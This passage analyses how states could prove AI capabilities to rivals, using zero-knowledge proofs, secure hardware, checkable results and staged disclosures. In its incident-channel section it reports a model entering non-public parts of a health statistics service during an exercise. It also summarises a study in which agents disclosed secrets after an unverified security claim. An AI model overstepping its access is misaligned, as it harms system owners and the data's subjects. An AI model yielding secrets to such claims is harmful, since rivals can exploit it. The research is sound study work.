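Blum's protocol does not prevent copying, because each side ends up with the other's whole secret. A key to an encrypted file also doesn't prove that the file contains what its owner promised. The protocol might help two governments swap sealed test results they had already agreed to share, but it would not help a government that wants to be believed while keeping its secret.

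### Proofs that give away nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof comes closer to what that government needs. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes it as a procedure that gives highly convincing evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof, without revealing anything about the proof.

A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. You can always tell, while a bluffer would be right half the time. Each correct answer doubles the odds that you are telling the truth, as each piece of evidence did in the earlier example, so twenty rounds would raise a belief of 1% above 99.9%. Unlike that evidence, the extra rounds add credibility without leaking anything more, and your friend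 would still not know which ball is red.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, applied the idea to solid objects. An inspector wants to know whether a warhead is the same as a reference warhead that she already believes is genuine. Neutrons passing through a warhead make bubbles in a row of detectors, and the pattern of bubbles would normally reveal its design. The owner therefore prepares the detectors in private, giving each one enough bubbles that a genuine warhead will bring every total to the same number:

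| | Bubbles already in the detector | Bubbles added by the warhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead, thick part | 700 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Genuine warhead, thin part | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Fake warhead, thick part | 700 | 650 | 1,350 |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine warhead they are all about 1,200, with random variation that she could have simulated herself, so she learns nothing about the design. A fake produces uneven totals, which also reveal something about how it differs from the real one, so an owner who cheats risks leaking secrets.

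The owner could try to prepare detectors that match a fake, so the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object, including the reference warhead. Suppose there are ten objects, nine of them fake, and the owner has prepared nine sets to match the fakes. The owner escapes detection if the inspector happens to give the one honest set to the reference warhead, a 10% chance, or if the test misses a mismatch. If the test misses one mismatch in ten, the owner's chance of escaping is at most 19%, and a second independent round would reduce it to less than 4%.

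Both sides have to trust the neutron source and the method of counting bubbles. The inspector also needs a reference warhead she believes is genuine, perhaps one she picked from a missile in service. The detectors contain no electronics, so neither side can hack them.

The experiment used two-inch steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads, viewed from one angle. An identical arrangement passed, and three altered arrangements failed by a wide margin. A fourth, with one steel cube replaced by an aluminium one, was borderline because a genuine object would produce a result that uneven about 1.3% of the time. The comparison works in principle, but detecting a subtle fake would require more measurements.

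### Equipment simple enough to inspect

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and displays only a limited result. Both sides have to trust the device, which is difficult because a modern chip has millions of parts too small to check with X-rays, and any of them could store data or falsify the result.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built an information barrier from about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, with no software. Inspectors can X-ray each component or take samples apart. Only 15 of the components handle the raw signal.

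Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different speeds, so a full record of when neutrons arrive would reveal a lot about a warhead's contents. The barrier counts arrivals in only two short periods that both sides agree on in advance. Uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive in one period and few of those in the other, so the ratio of the two counts falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. The owner also puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The inspector can't tell how much of the absorption is due to the foil, but she can compare two objects measured behind the same foil.

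In the test, highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372. Depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235 and served as a fake, gave 0.482. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in a billion tests. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested plutonium or fakes with the right material in the wrong shape, and they haven't worked out how the two sides would certify the equipment.

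As a safeguard, Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply several copies of the device and that the owner destroy all but two to examine them. They put the chance of missing a substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)] for n copies, or one in 45 for ten. This is the chance that two rigged copies both survive. If only one of the ten were rigged, it would survive one time in five, so the owner would want more copies than the formula implies.

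### Proving an AI model's score

Zero-knowledge proofs also work on calculations, including those of an AI model. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a test in which the laboratory first sends a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). This prevents it from changing the weights later. The auditor then chooses the test questions, and the laboratory returns a score with a proof that the committed weights produced it, without revealing the weights to the auditor.

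This would remove two of the doubts about AI evidence described earlier. The laboratory couldn't pick a flattering test or pass off the work of human experts as the model's.

The prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens, or pieces of text, and less than half a second to check the proof. Liang and colleagues added up measurements of separate operations on synthetic data, so they did not produce a complete proof about a working model.

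Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare the performance of such systems. One takes about 13 minutes to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's processing of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a hacking test that used a million tokens would take about four and a half days to prove. A commercial system called Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, a rate at which the same test would take about five hours. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs, and judged that the proofs still needed research before anyone could use them on the largest models. Performance is hard to compare across systems, but speed seems to be becoming less of an obstacle.

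Other limits would remain even if proofs took no computing power to produce. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor has to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which a leading laboratory may want to keep secret. The laboratory also sees the auditor's questions, so a rival government acting as auditor would reveal which capabilities worry it. The proof covers the model's calculations on given text, whereas a real cyberattack also depends on how the model uses other software and how the target responds.

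### Go-betweens that forget

With a zero-knowledge proof, both sides must specify the question in advance. A go-between could instead look at the secret itself and decide what to ask. Human inspectors can do this, but they remember what they saw.

Schlegel and Sun consider what would change if rival countries could promise to forget what they learned about each other. Each country could send a general to inspect the other's weapons, and the two sides could negotiate based on what both generals had seen. The generals would then forget the details, so neither country could use them in an attack. People can't be made to forget in this way, but an AI agent's operator can delete its memory. The main difficulty is proving that nobody kept a copy.

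Secure hardware is meant to let one side prove a capability while revealing less to the other. It runs a program in a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It also produces an attestation, a digital signature that shows which program is running. Both sides can read the program beforehand and check that it deletes everything except the agreed result.

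Stephenson and colleagues propose a system in which an inventor's AI agent shows an idea to an investor's agent inside such hardware. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes the whole conversation. In the earlier example of an idea worth 40 without investment and 100 with it, the agents would split the additional 60 equally, so the inventor would get 70 and the investor 30.

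A state that wants its rival to believe it would need a different program, one that releases a verdict, such as "the system passed", and deletes everything else. If the hardware deleted everything, the rival would learn nothing.

Such hardware is only safe for secrets below a certain value. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several hardware operators, so that k of them would have to conspire to recover it. If each attempt to break in has a chance p of detection, and an operator who is caught loses C, their limit on the secret's value is:

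k × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] × C / (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 10, one operator can protect a secret worth up to 10, and three can protect one worth up to 210. Each of the three would have a 12.5% chance of gaining 70 and an 87.5% chance of losing 10, which just cancel out. (An intermediate step in the paper uses a different chance of detection, but the final formula fits this reading.)

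The limit depends on the operators making separate decisions. If one government can order all three to cooperate and protect them from punishment, the secret is hardly safe. For a secret worth more than the limit, Stephenson and colleagues advise showing the go-between only part of it, which again requires deciding how much to reveal.

Their paper is theoretical, but Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how AI agents might behave in this role. They had ten language models act as sellers of an invention, and another model scored how much each seller disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything:

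| What the selling agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| It was in secure hardware, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It was in secure hardware, and a check confirmed this | 0.468 |
| It was in secure hardware, but a check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. But an unverified claim of security increased disclosure much more than adding a successful check did, and three models disclosed less after a successful check than after the claim alone. A rival might therefore be able to extract secrets from such an agent just by telling it that disclosing them was safe.

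None of these conversations took place in secure hardware, and newer models may judge the evidence better. The discloser could also check the attestation before giving the agent any secrets, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgement.

### What exists for AI systems

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of these methods for AI. It describes six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Most of these would help show that a state is following rules, but to prove a capability, a discloser needs a place where the receiver can test a model without taking it away.

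Confidential computing, a form of secure hardware, could let a discloser prove a model's capability without handing over the model. The discloser supplies an encrypted model, the receiver supplies encrypted tests, and the chip runs the tests and releases only the result. Some AI chips already have this feature, and Schlegel and Sun cite research that found it slowed one kind of chip by no more than 7%. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technology with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which proposes keeping both the model and the test questions secret, says the main bottleneck in early pilots was legal agreements and code review, not computing costs.

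The organizations in these pilots were willing to work together and could trust the same chip makers, which would not be easy for the United States and China. Baker and colleagues report that security researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections on leading companies' hardware. In 2024 alone, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't fix a flaw in the hardware itself after a chip leaves the factory. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), there are still no common standards for checking that different makers' secure hardware works as intended, and demonstrations remain well short of systems in everyday use.

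Baker and colleagues' alternative is a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The receiver supplies and secures the chips, so it can trust the results. The discloser controls the surrounding room and checks everything that leaves it, including people, cables and radio signals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar proposal for a neutral cluster that would check records of AI training. Nobody had built a jointly guarded cluster of this kind when Baker and colleagues wrote, and they list it among the problems that still need work.

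Limiting how much information can leave a computing cluster protects some secrets better than others. The weights of a trillion-parameter model might take up eight trillion bits, so a few thousand bits would be useless for stealing them. But a few thousand bits can hold several sentences, which could describe an important training method. Human inspectors working inside the cluster could also remember the method. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI auditors instead, because operators could wipe the AIs' memories, but doubt that AI agents are reliable enough yet.

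A state that wants to prove it is *not* doing something needs more than a secure test of one model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world so that a rival could later check for undeclared work.

### What the devices can't hide

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals the statement it proves. If the most important disclosure is that a capability is possible, as Smyth argued about the atomic bomb, such proofs barely help.

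The receiver also has to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who gets proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, pays for what he assumes is a forklift, and receives an elephant. A government might similarly get proof that a system can find software flaws, and only later wonder whether it needs expert help to do so.

A rival can ask more questions, but the answers together reveal more than any one of them, even if each comes with a perfect zero-knowledge proof. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. Proving that a system can break into a certain network reveals a capability. Also proving that it is a small model trained without human examples starts to reveal the method. The discloser would still have to decide which statements to prove, in what order, and when to stop.

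It would also have to introduce the device itself carefully. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then having the best available experts try to break the technology, and only then adopting it widely. Two rivals might begin by testing models that are already public, so that a failure would do them little harm.

But several successful pilots would be weak evidence that the device is safe. A state that had built a hidden flaw into the hardware would, like the bad partner described earlier, wait for a secret worth stealing before using it. Taking the equipment apart could expose the flaw before then, which is a good reason to prefer devices as simple as Kowitt and colleagues' circuit, even if they can be used to answer fewer questions.

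## What AI disclosures prove and what they give away

Most of the devices that could prove a claim while hiding the secret behind it are still prototypes. A developer that wants to convince a rival today has to choose among more ordinary kinds of evidence. Here are six of them, ranked from the least revealing to the most:

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaks | Can a bluffer fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
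| Assertion | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Yes, at no cost |
| A result anyone can check | That someone solved this problem at least once | The answer, but rarely the method | Hardly ever, though people may have done the work |
| Scores from an outside tester | How often the system succeeds at the tester's tasks | Roughly where it is strong and weak | Yes, with a friendly tester or by training on the test |
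| A test set by the rival | How often it succeeds at tasks the rival cares about | Whatever the rival can record during the test | Only with hidden human help |
| Supervised access | How it handles questions the rival makes up on the spot | Answers the rival can study or train on | Only with hidden human help or a different system |
| Methods | Little, until the rival has built the system itself | Almost everything | Yes, and a false recipe may take months to expose |

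The proof gets stronger down most of the table but is much weaker in the last row, a description of the training method. A rival can't tell whether the method works without using it to train a model, and if it does work, the rival then has the capability. A discloser that only wants to be believed therefore has no reason to reveal its methods.

Officials rely heavily on assertion. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Beijing wanted to discuss safeguards because America led in AI (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The US government would have had just as much reason to say this if it were losing its lead. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the United States can signal strength to China by talking about military AI. If Fearon is right about costless announcements, officials would have to bring some evidence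 for that to work.

An outside tester's score is less convincing when the tester has a reason to favor the model's developer. CAISI is part of the US government, so a Chinese official might reasonably discount a high score it gave an American model. A high score for a Chinese model would be more convincing, since CAISI has little reason to overrate one.

Access can reveal more than it seems to, because a developer can train its own model on another model's answers (distillation). According to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026), American companies suspected that Chinese ones had used thousands of fake accounts to collect such answers. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that three US agencies formally accused six Chinese firms in September, and that China called the accusation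 groundless. A supervised session with 200 questions would yield far less than thousands of accounts. But the rival would choose the questions, and could use them to learn how the system handles the problems that the rival's own models are worst at.

### Results that anyone can check

Some problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. Finding the combination of a lock can take days, but trying it takes a few seconds. If a developer's AI solves such a problem, a rival can check the answer without access to the AI.

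On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked that the code stated the hypothesis correctly, that it compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that independent programs accepted the proof.

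The first and third checks would have been the hardest for a bluffer to pass. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that specialists had examined. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore couldn't word the statement to suit his proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the four criteria nine days earlier, so they also existed before the proof.

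Outsiders needed very little time to check the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors on the day of the release, and that an independently written checker accepted the full proof within half an hour. He ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. A rival government would probably prefer to use something else, and it could, because other people have written checkers in several programming languages.

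The proof gives away little about how Anthropic built Claude. When KIberblick reported the certification, nobody had yet understood the proof itself. But 17 million lines of a leading model's work might help a rival train its own model to write proofs.

The proof's length is evidence that a machine did much of the writing. At 100 lines a day and 250 working days a year, one person would need 680 years to write it. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his computer checks confirmed it. One person could write that version in about three years at the same rate. If Anthropic had released only the short version, a sceptic could more easily have suspected a team of mathematicians of writing it. The short version would probably also have been easier to learn from.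 A discloser that wants to prove a capability and teach as little as possible is therefore better off publishing the unreadable proof first.

Anthropic had announced another checkable result in October, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Widely used American encryption standards depend on numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied these without explanation for a 2000 standard, and some people suspected that it had picked them to give itself a secret way in. An internal Claude model worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

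Reproducing the seeds is very strong evidence that the answer is right, because a wrong explanation would almost never produce them. Someone who runs the generator from the correct starting time should get the same seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so even a trillion wrong guesses would have less than one chance in 10³⁶ of matching a given seed. The unclaimed bounty is some evidence that people found the question hard. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase.

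The result makes secret access much less plausible. Anthropic gives away almost nothing by revealing the result, because it contains no information about how to train a model that could find it.

### What a solved problem leaves open

Checking an answer shows only whether it is correct. Anthropic says the model took less than half an hour to trace the seeds, but Valsorda could have reproduced the result even if the model had taken a year. He also couldn't tell from the result how much computing power the search used, or how many other puzzles the model had failed to solve.

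The cost matters a great deal to a rival preparing for a conflict. If a system can break into a military network but uses $50 million of computing power per attempt, the rival would need to protect its few most important networks. If each attempt costs $500, it would have to worry about all of them. A successful break-in could look the same in both cases.

A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. A laboratory that tries 500 famous problems and solves one has a success rate of 0.2%, yet it can publish the same proof as a laboratory that solves half of them. Publishing only the successes hardly weakens the claim that a system can solve such a problem at all, since a bluffer would have almost no chance with any of the 500, but it does weaken the claim that the system can do so whenever its owner wants. Success on tasks the rival chooses in advance is much better evidence of reliability.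 Given ten such tasks, a system that succeeds half the time will complete nine or more only about 1% of the time.

The code also doesn't show how much human help the system needed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A rival can't work out from the finished proof how much of that guidance was necessary. This uncertainty may not reassure the rival much, because a government with a strong AI programme can usually find strong experts too. The need for guidance becomes important when the claim is about scale, because a country might have twenty people who can guide a system through a difficult attack, but not twenty thousand.

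Success in mathematics is also weak evidence of military capability. Lean rejects a false step at once, so a model can fail thousands of times in private and try again. An intruder in a real network often doesn't know what went wrong, and one mistake may alert the defenders. The Riemann proof should therefore raise a rival's confidence that the laboratory has a very capable general system much more than its confidence that the system could win a war. The seeds, though far less famous, are probably better evidence of military capability, because working out how someone generated a number is close to what codebreakers do.

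### Demonstrations that use up the capability

Showing a rival an unpatched software flaw that an AI has found proves the AI's capability but also gives up part of it, because the rival can then repair the flaw. Showing the rival a proof of a theorem doesn't have this drawback, since the proof remains valid after others have read it.

Such a demonstration can be persuasive partly because the laboratory has to give up something useful. Suppose its system finds 20 serious flaws a month, and each lasts six months on average before someone else finds and repairs it. The laboratory will have a stock of about 120, and if it gives away ten, it loses half a month's work. A bluffer that relies on human experts who find one flaw a month will have a stock of about six, so it usually couldn't give away ten. A rival that receives ten flaws of different kinds together can therefore infer something about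 how fast the laboratory finds them, which it couldn't do from one flaw.

The laboratory can reduce the expense by waiting for the flaws to expire:

1. It writes a description of each flaw, adds a long random number, and publishes a fingerprint of the text. Anyone who has the text can compute the fingerprint, but nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text.
2. It waits until the software's maker has repaired the flaw, either because the laboratory reported it or because somebody else did.
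3. It publishes the description and the random number. The rival recomputes the fingerprint and sees that the laboratory knew about the flaw before the repair.

The random number prevents the rival from guessing likely descriptions and testing them against the fingerprint. The laboratory gives up little with this method, since it could no longer have used the flaw after the repair anyway. But the rival learns only what the laboratory could do some months ago. The laboratory should also wait to reveal the description until most users have installed the repair, given how cheaply GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into attacks.

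Revealing a capability in small steps doesn't help a government that has only one hidden way into a rival's military command network, because even a hint about which network is affected could lead the rival to search it. The government would have to demonstrate the same skill on a different target.

A test set by the rival can also cause the discloser to lose a capability by accident. If the rival builds a practice network from ordinary commercial software and invites the discloser to break in, the rival can record every message the network receives. A successful attack would then reveal whatever software flaw the AI used.

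### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China have not agreed to exchange these kinds of evidence. On 20 September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

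Later that week President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical except that the White House uses its preferred term, "super intelligence", where China uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

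The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Xinhua account doesn't mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

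None of these announcements commits either country to show the other what its AI can do. The closest is a remark by Bessent in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to EconoTimes, China's public summary of the September agreement did not list this subject.

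Rivals could discuss testing methods without revealing any results. Agreeing on a test in advance could also make later results more convincing, because it would leave less room to dispute them. The article *MAD problem* describes a version in which America and China adopt common safety tests and keep the findings to themselves. It cites Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who notes that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for developing AI.

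The incident channel might disclose capabilities, though neither government has described it that way. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI admitted one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal exercise. If the United States had reported a similar incident to China through the channel, China would have learned that an American model could get into such a system. It would have had some reason to believe the report, because a government gains little by inventing an embarrassing accident. But the United States would not have chosen what to reveal or when. A government that wanted to hide the ability would be tempted to send the alert late or make it vague.

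Meetings also give away information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing. She wants talks to continue because they show the United States where China is going with AI, what has succeeded and failed, and what vulnerabilities the United States might exploit. Chinese officials can read her comments too, which gives them a reason to say less.

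### Confidence-building and the pull towards verification

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues for judging the September measures as confidence-building. They are voluntary attempts to reduce opacity and the risk of accidental escalation. They include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power. She sees a basis for them in worries both governments share. China warned in a 2021 paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, and in 2024 the two countries affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

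Someone who wanted stronger guarantees might ask for verification. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. To check compliance, a monitor might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily it uses them. From this information, the monitor could also learn how fast the country can mobilize computing power and which facilities do national security work. This is a version of Coe and Vaynman's problem, and Daley thinks AI makes it worse because a rival can store the data and analyse it later with better systems.

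Even very limited reports would reveal more when combined. Suppose a laboratory certifies each week only whether it is carrying out a large training run. A year of these reports would show when each run began and how long it lasted, which might be enough to predict when the next model will be ready.

Daley's main claim is that the difficulties reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves its rival in doubt. Politicians who oppose the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access. In early 1963, for example, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspections.

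Daley focuses mostly on proving that a state is not doing something, which is harder than proving that it can do something. A rival can check a mathematical proof without entering the laboratory that produced it or trusting the laboratory's records. This kind of evidence avoids the worst of the cycle Daley describes, but not all of it. The dates of a laboratory's results still show how often it gets a stronger model, and a rival can always say that it needs one more test.

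Lonergan's measures avoid the cycle because they verify nothing, so on their own they give neither side much reason to believe a claim about capability. Their main use to a discloser may be to keep a demonstration from being misread. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A government that planned to demonstrate a hacking system could announce the time and target through the incident channel beforehand. This would help only if the other side answered. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

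Daley also limits his argument to rivals who both value early warning. A state that expects a decisive and lasting lead has little reason to accept monitoring, because it would be giving up that lead. It may have a stronger reason to show off a few results, but it may also lose more if they leak.

### A sequence and where to stop

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests "selective sharing" between the United States and China. The two countries could start with limited information about AI incidents, some of it already public, and gradually share more. Evidence of AI capabilities could be shared gradually in a similar way.

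Suppose a government wants its rival to believe that its AI can break into well-defended networks. The rival thinks there is a 10% chance that this is true, and would be deterred from attacking if it thought the chance was at least 90%. The numbers below are invented, and the harm is measured on a scale where revealing everything does 100:

| Step | Odds multiplied by | Rival's belief | Total harm |
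|---|---|---|---|
| Before any disclosure | – | 10% | 0 |
| 1. Solve a codebreaking puzzle that an outsider has posted | 3 | 25% | 1 |
| 2. Reveal repaired flaws whose fingerprints it published earlier | 4 | 57% | 3 |
| 3. Take tests agreed in advance, and publish every result | 3 | 80% | 6 |
| 4. Break into a network that the rival has built | 5 | 95% | 16 |
| 5. Let the rival's experts question the system | 2 | 98% | 46 |
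| 6. Hand over the training methods | 1 | 98% | 100 |

The order follows the earlier rule of starting with the evidence that proves the most relative to the harm of revealing it. The first step only triples the odds, because a laboratory can be good at puzzles but poor at attacking networks. The fourth is the most persuasive because the rival designs the test.

In this example the government should stop after the fourth step. By then the rival's belief has passed 90%, and the fifth step would raise it by less than three percentage points while nearly tripling the total harm. The sixth would add no credibility. If the rival only needed to be 80% sure, the government could stop after the third step, with 6 points of harm instead of 16.

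In the fourth step, the rival should build the network from software written for the occasion, so that the system has to find new flaws and doesn't use any that the government is keeping secret. The government should run the system in its own facilities, where the rival can see only what passes over the connection. A short time limit would help rule out human involvement, since twenty experts might break into one machine in a day but would struggle to break into 200 in an hour.

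The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but they may not be. If the rival suspects that one team of human hackers could have produced both the second and third results, the third adds nothing, and the rival's belief reaches only 87% after four steps. The government would then probably do better to repeat the fourth step on a different kind of network than to allow questioning, though it might be tempted to. Even if repeating the step only doubled the odds, belief would rise to 93%.

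The rival's behaviour could also be a reason to stop sooner. If it uses the repaired flaws to attack people who haven't updated their software, the government has learned something about the rival while giving away fairly little. If it responds to the third step by preparing to strike first, more proof could increase the danger.

Before the fourth step, the government should ask the rival to name a result that would change its policy. Having named one, the rival would find it harder to raise the standard afterwards, as Daley fears. If the rival refuses, the government has good reason to stop at 80%, since the next demonstration might leak more than the first three combined without changing the rival's policy.
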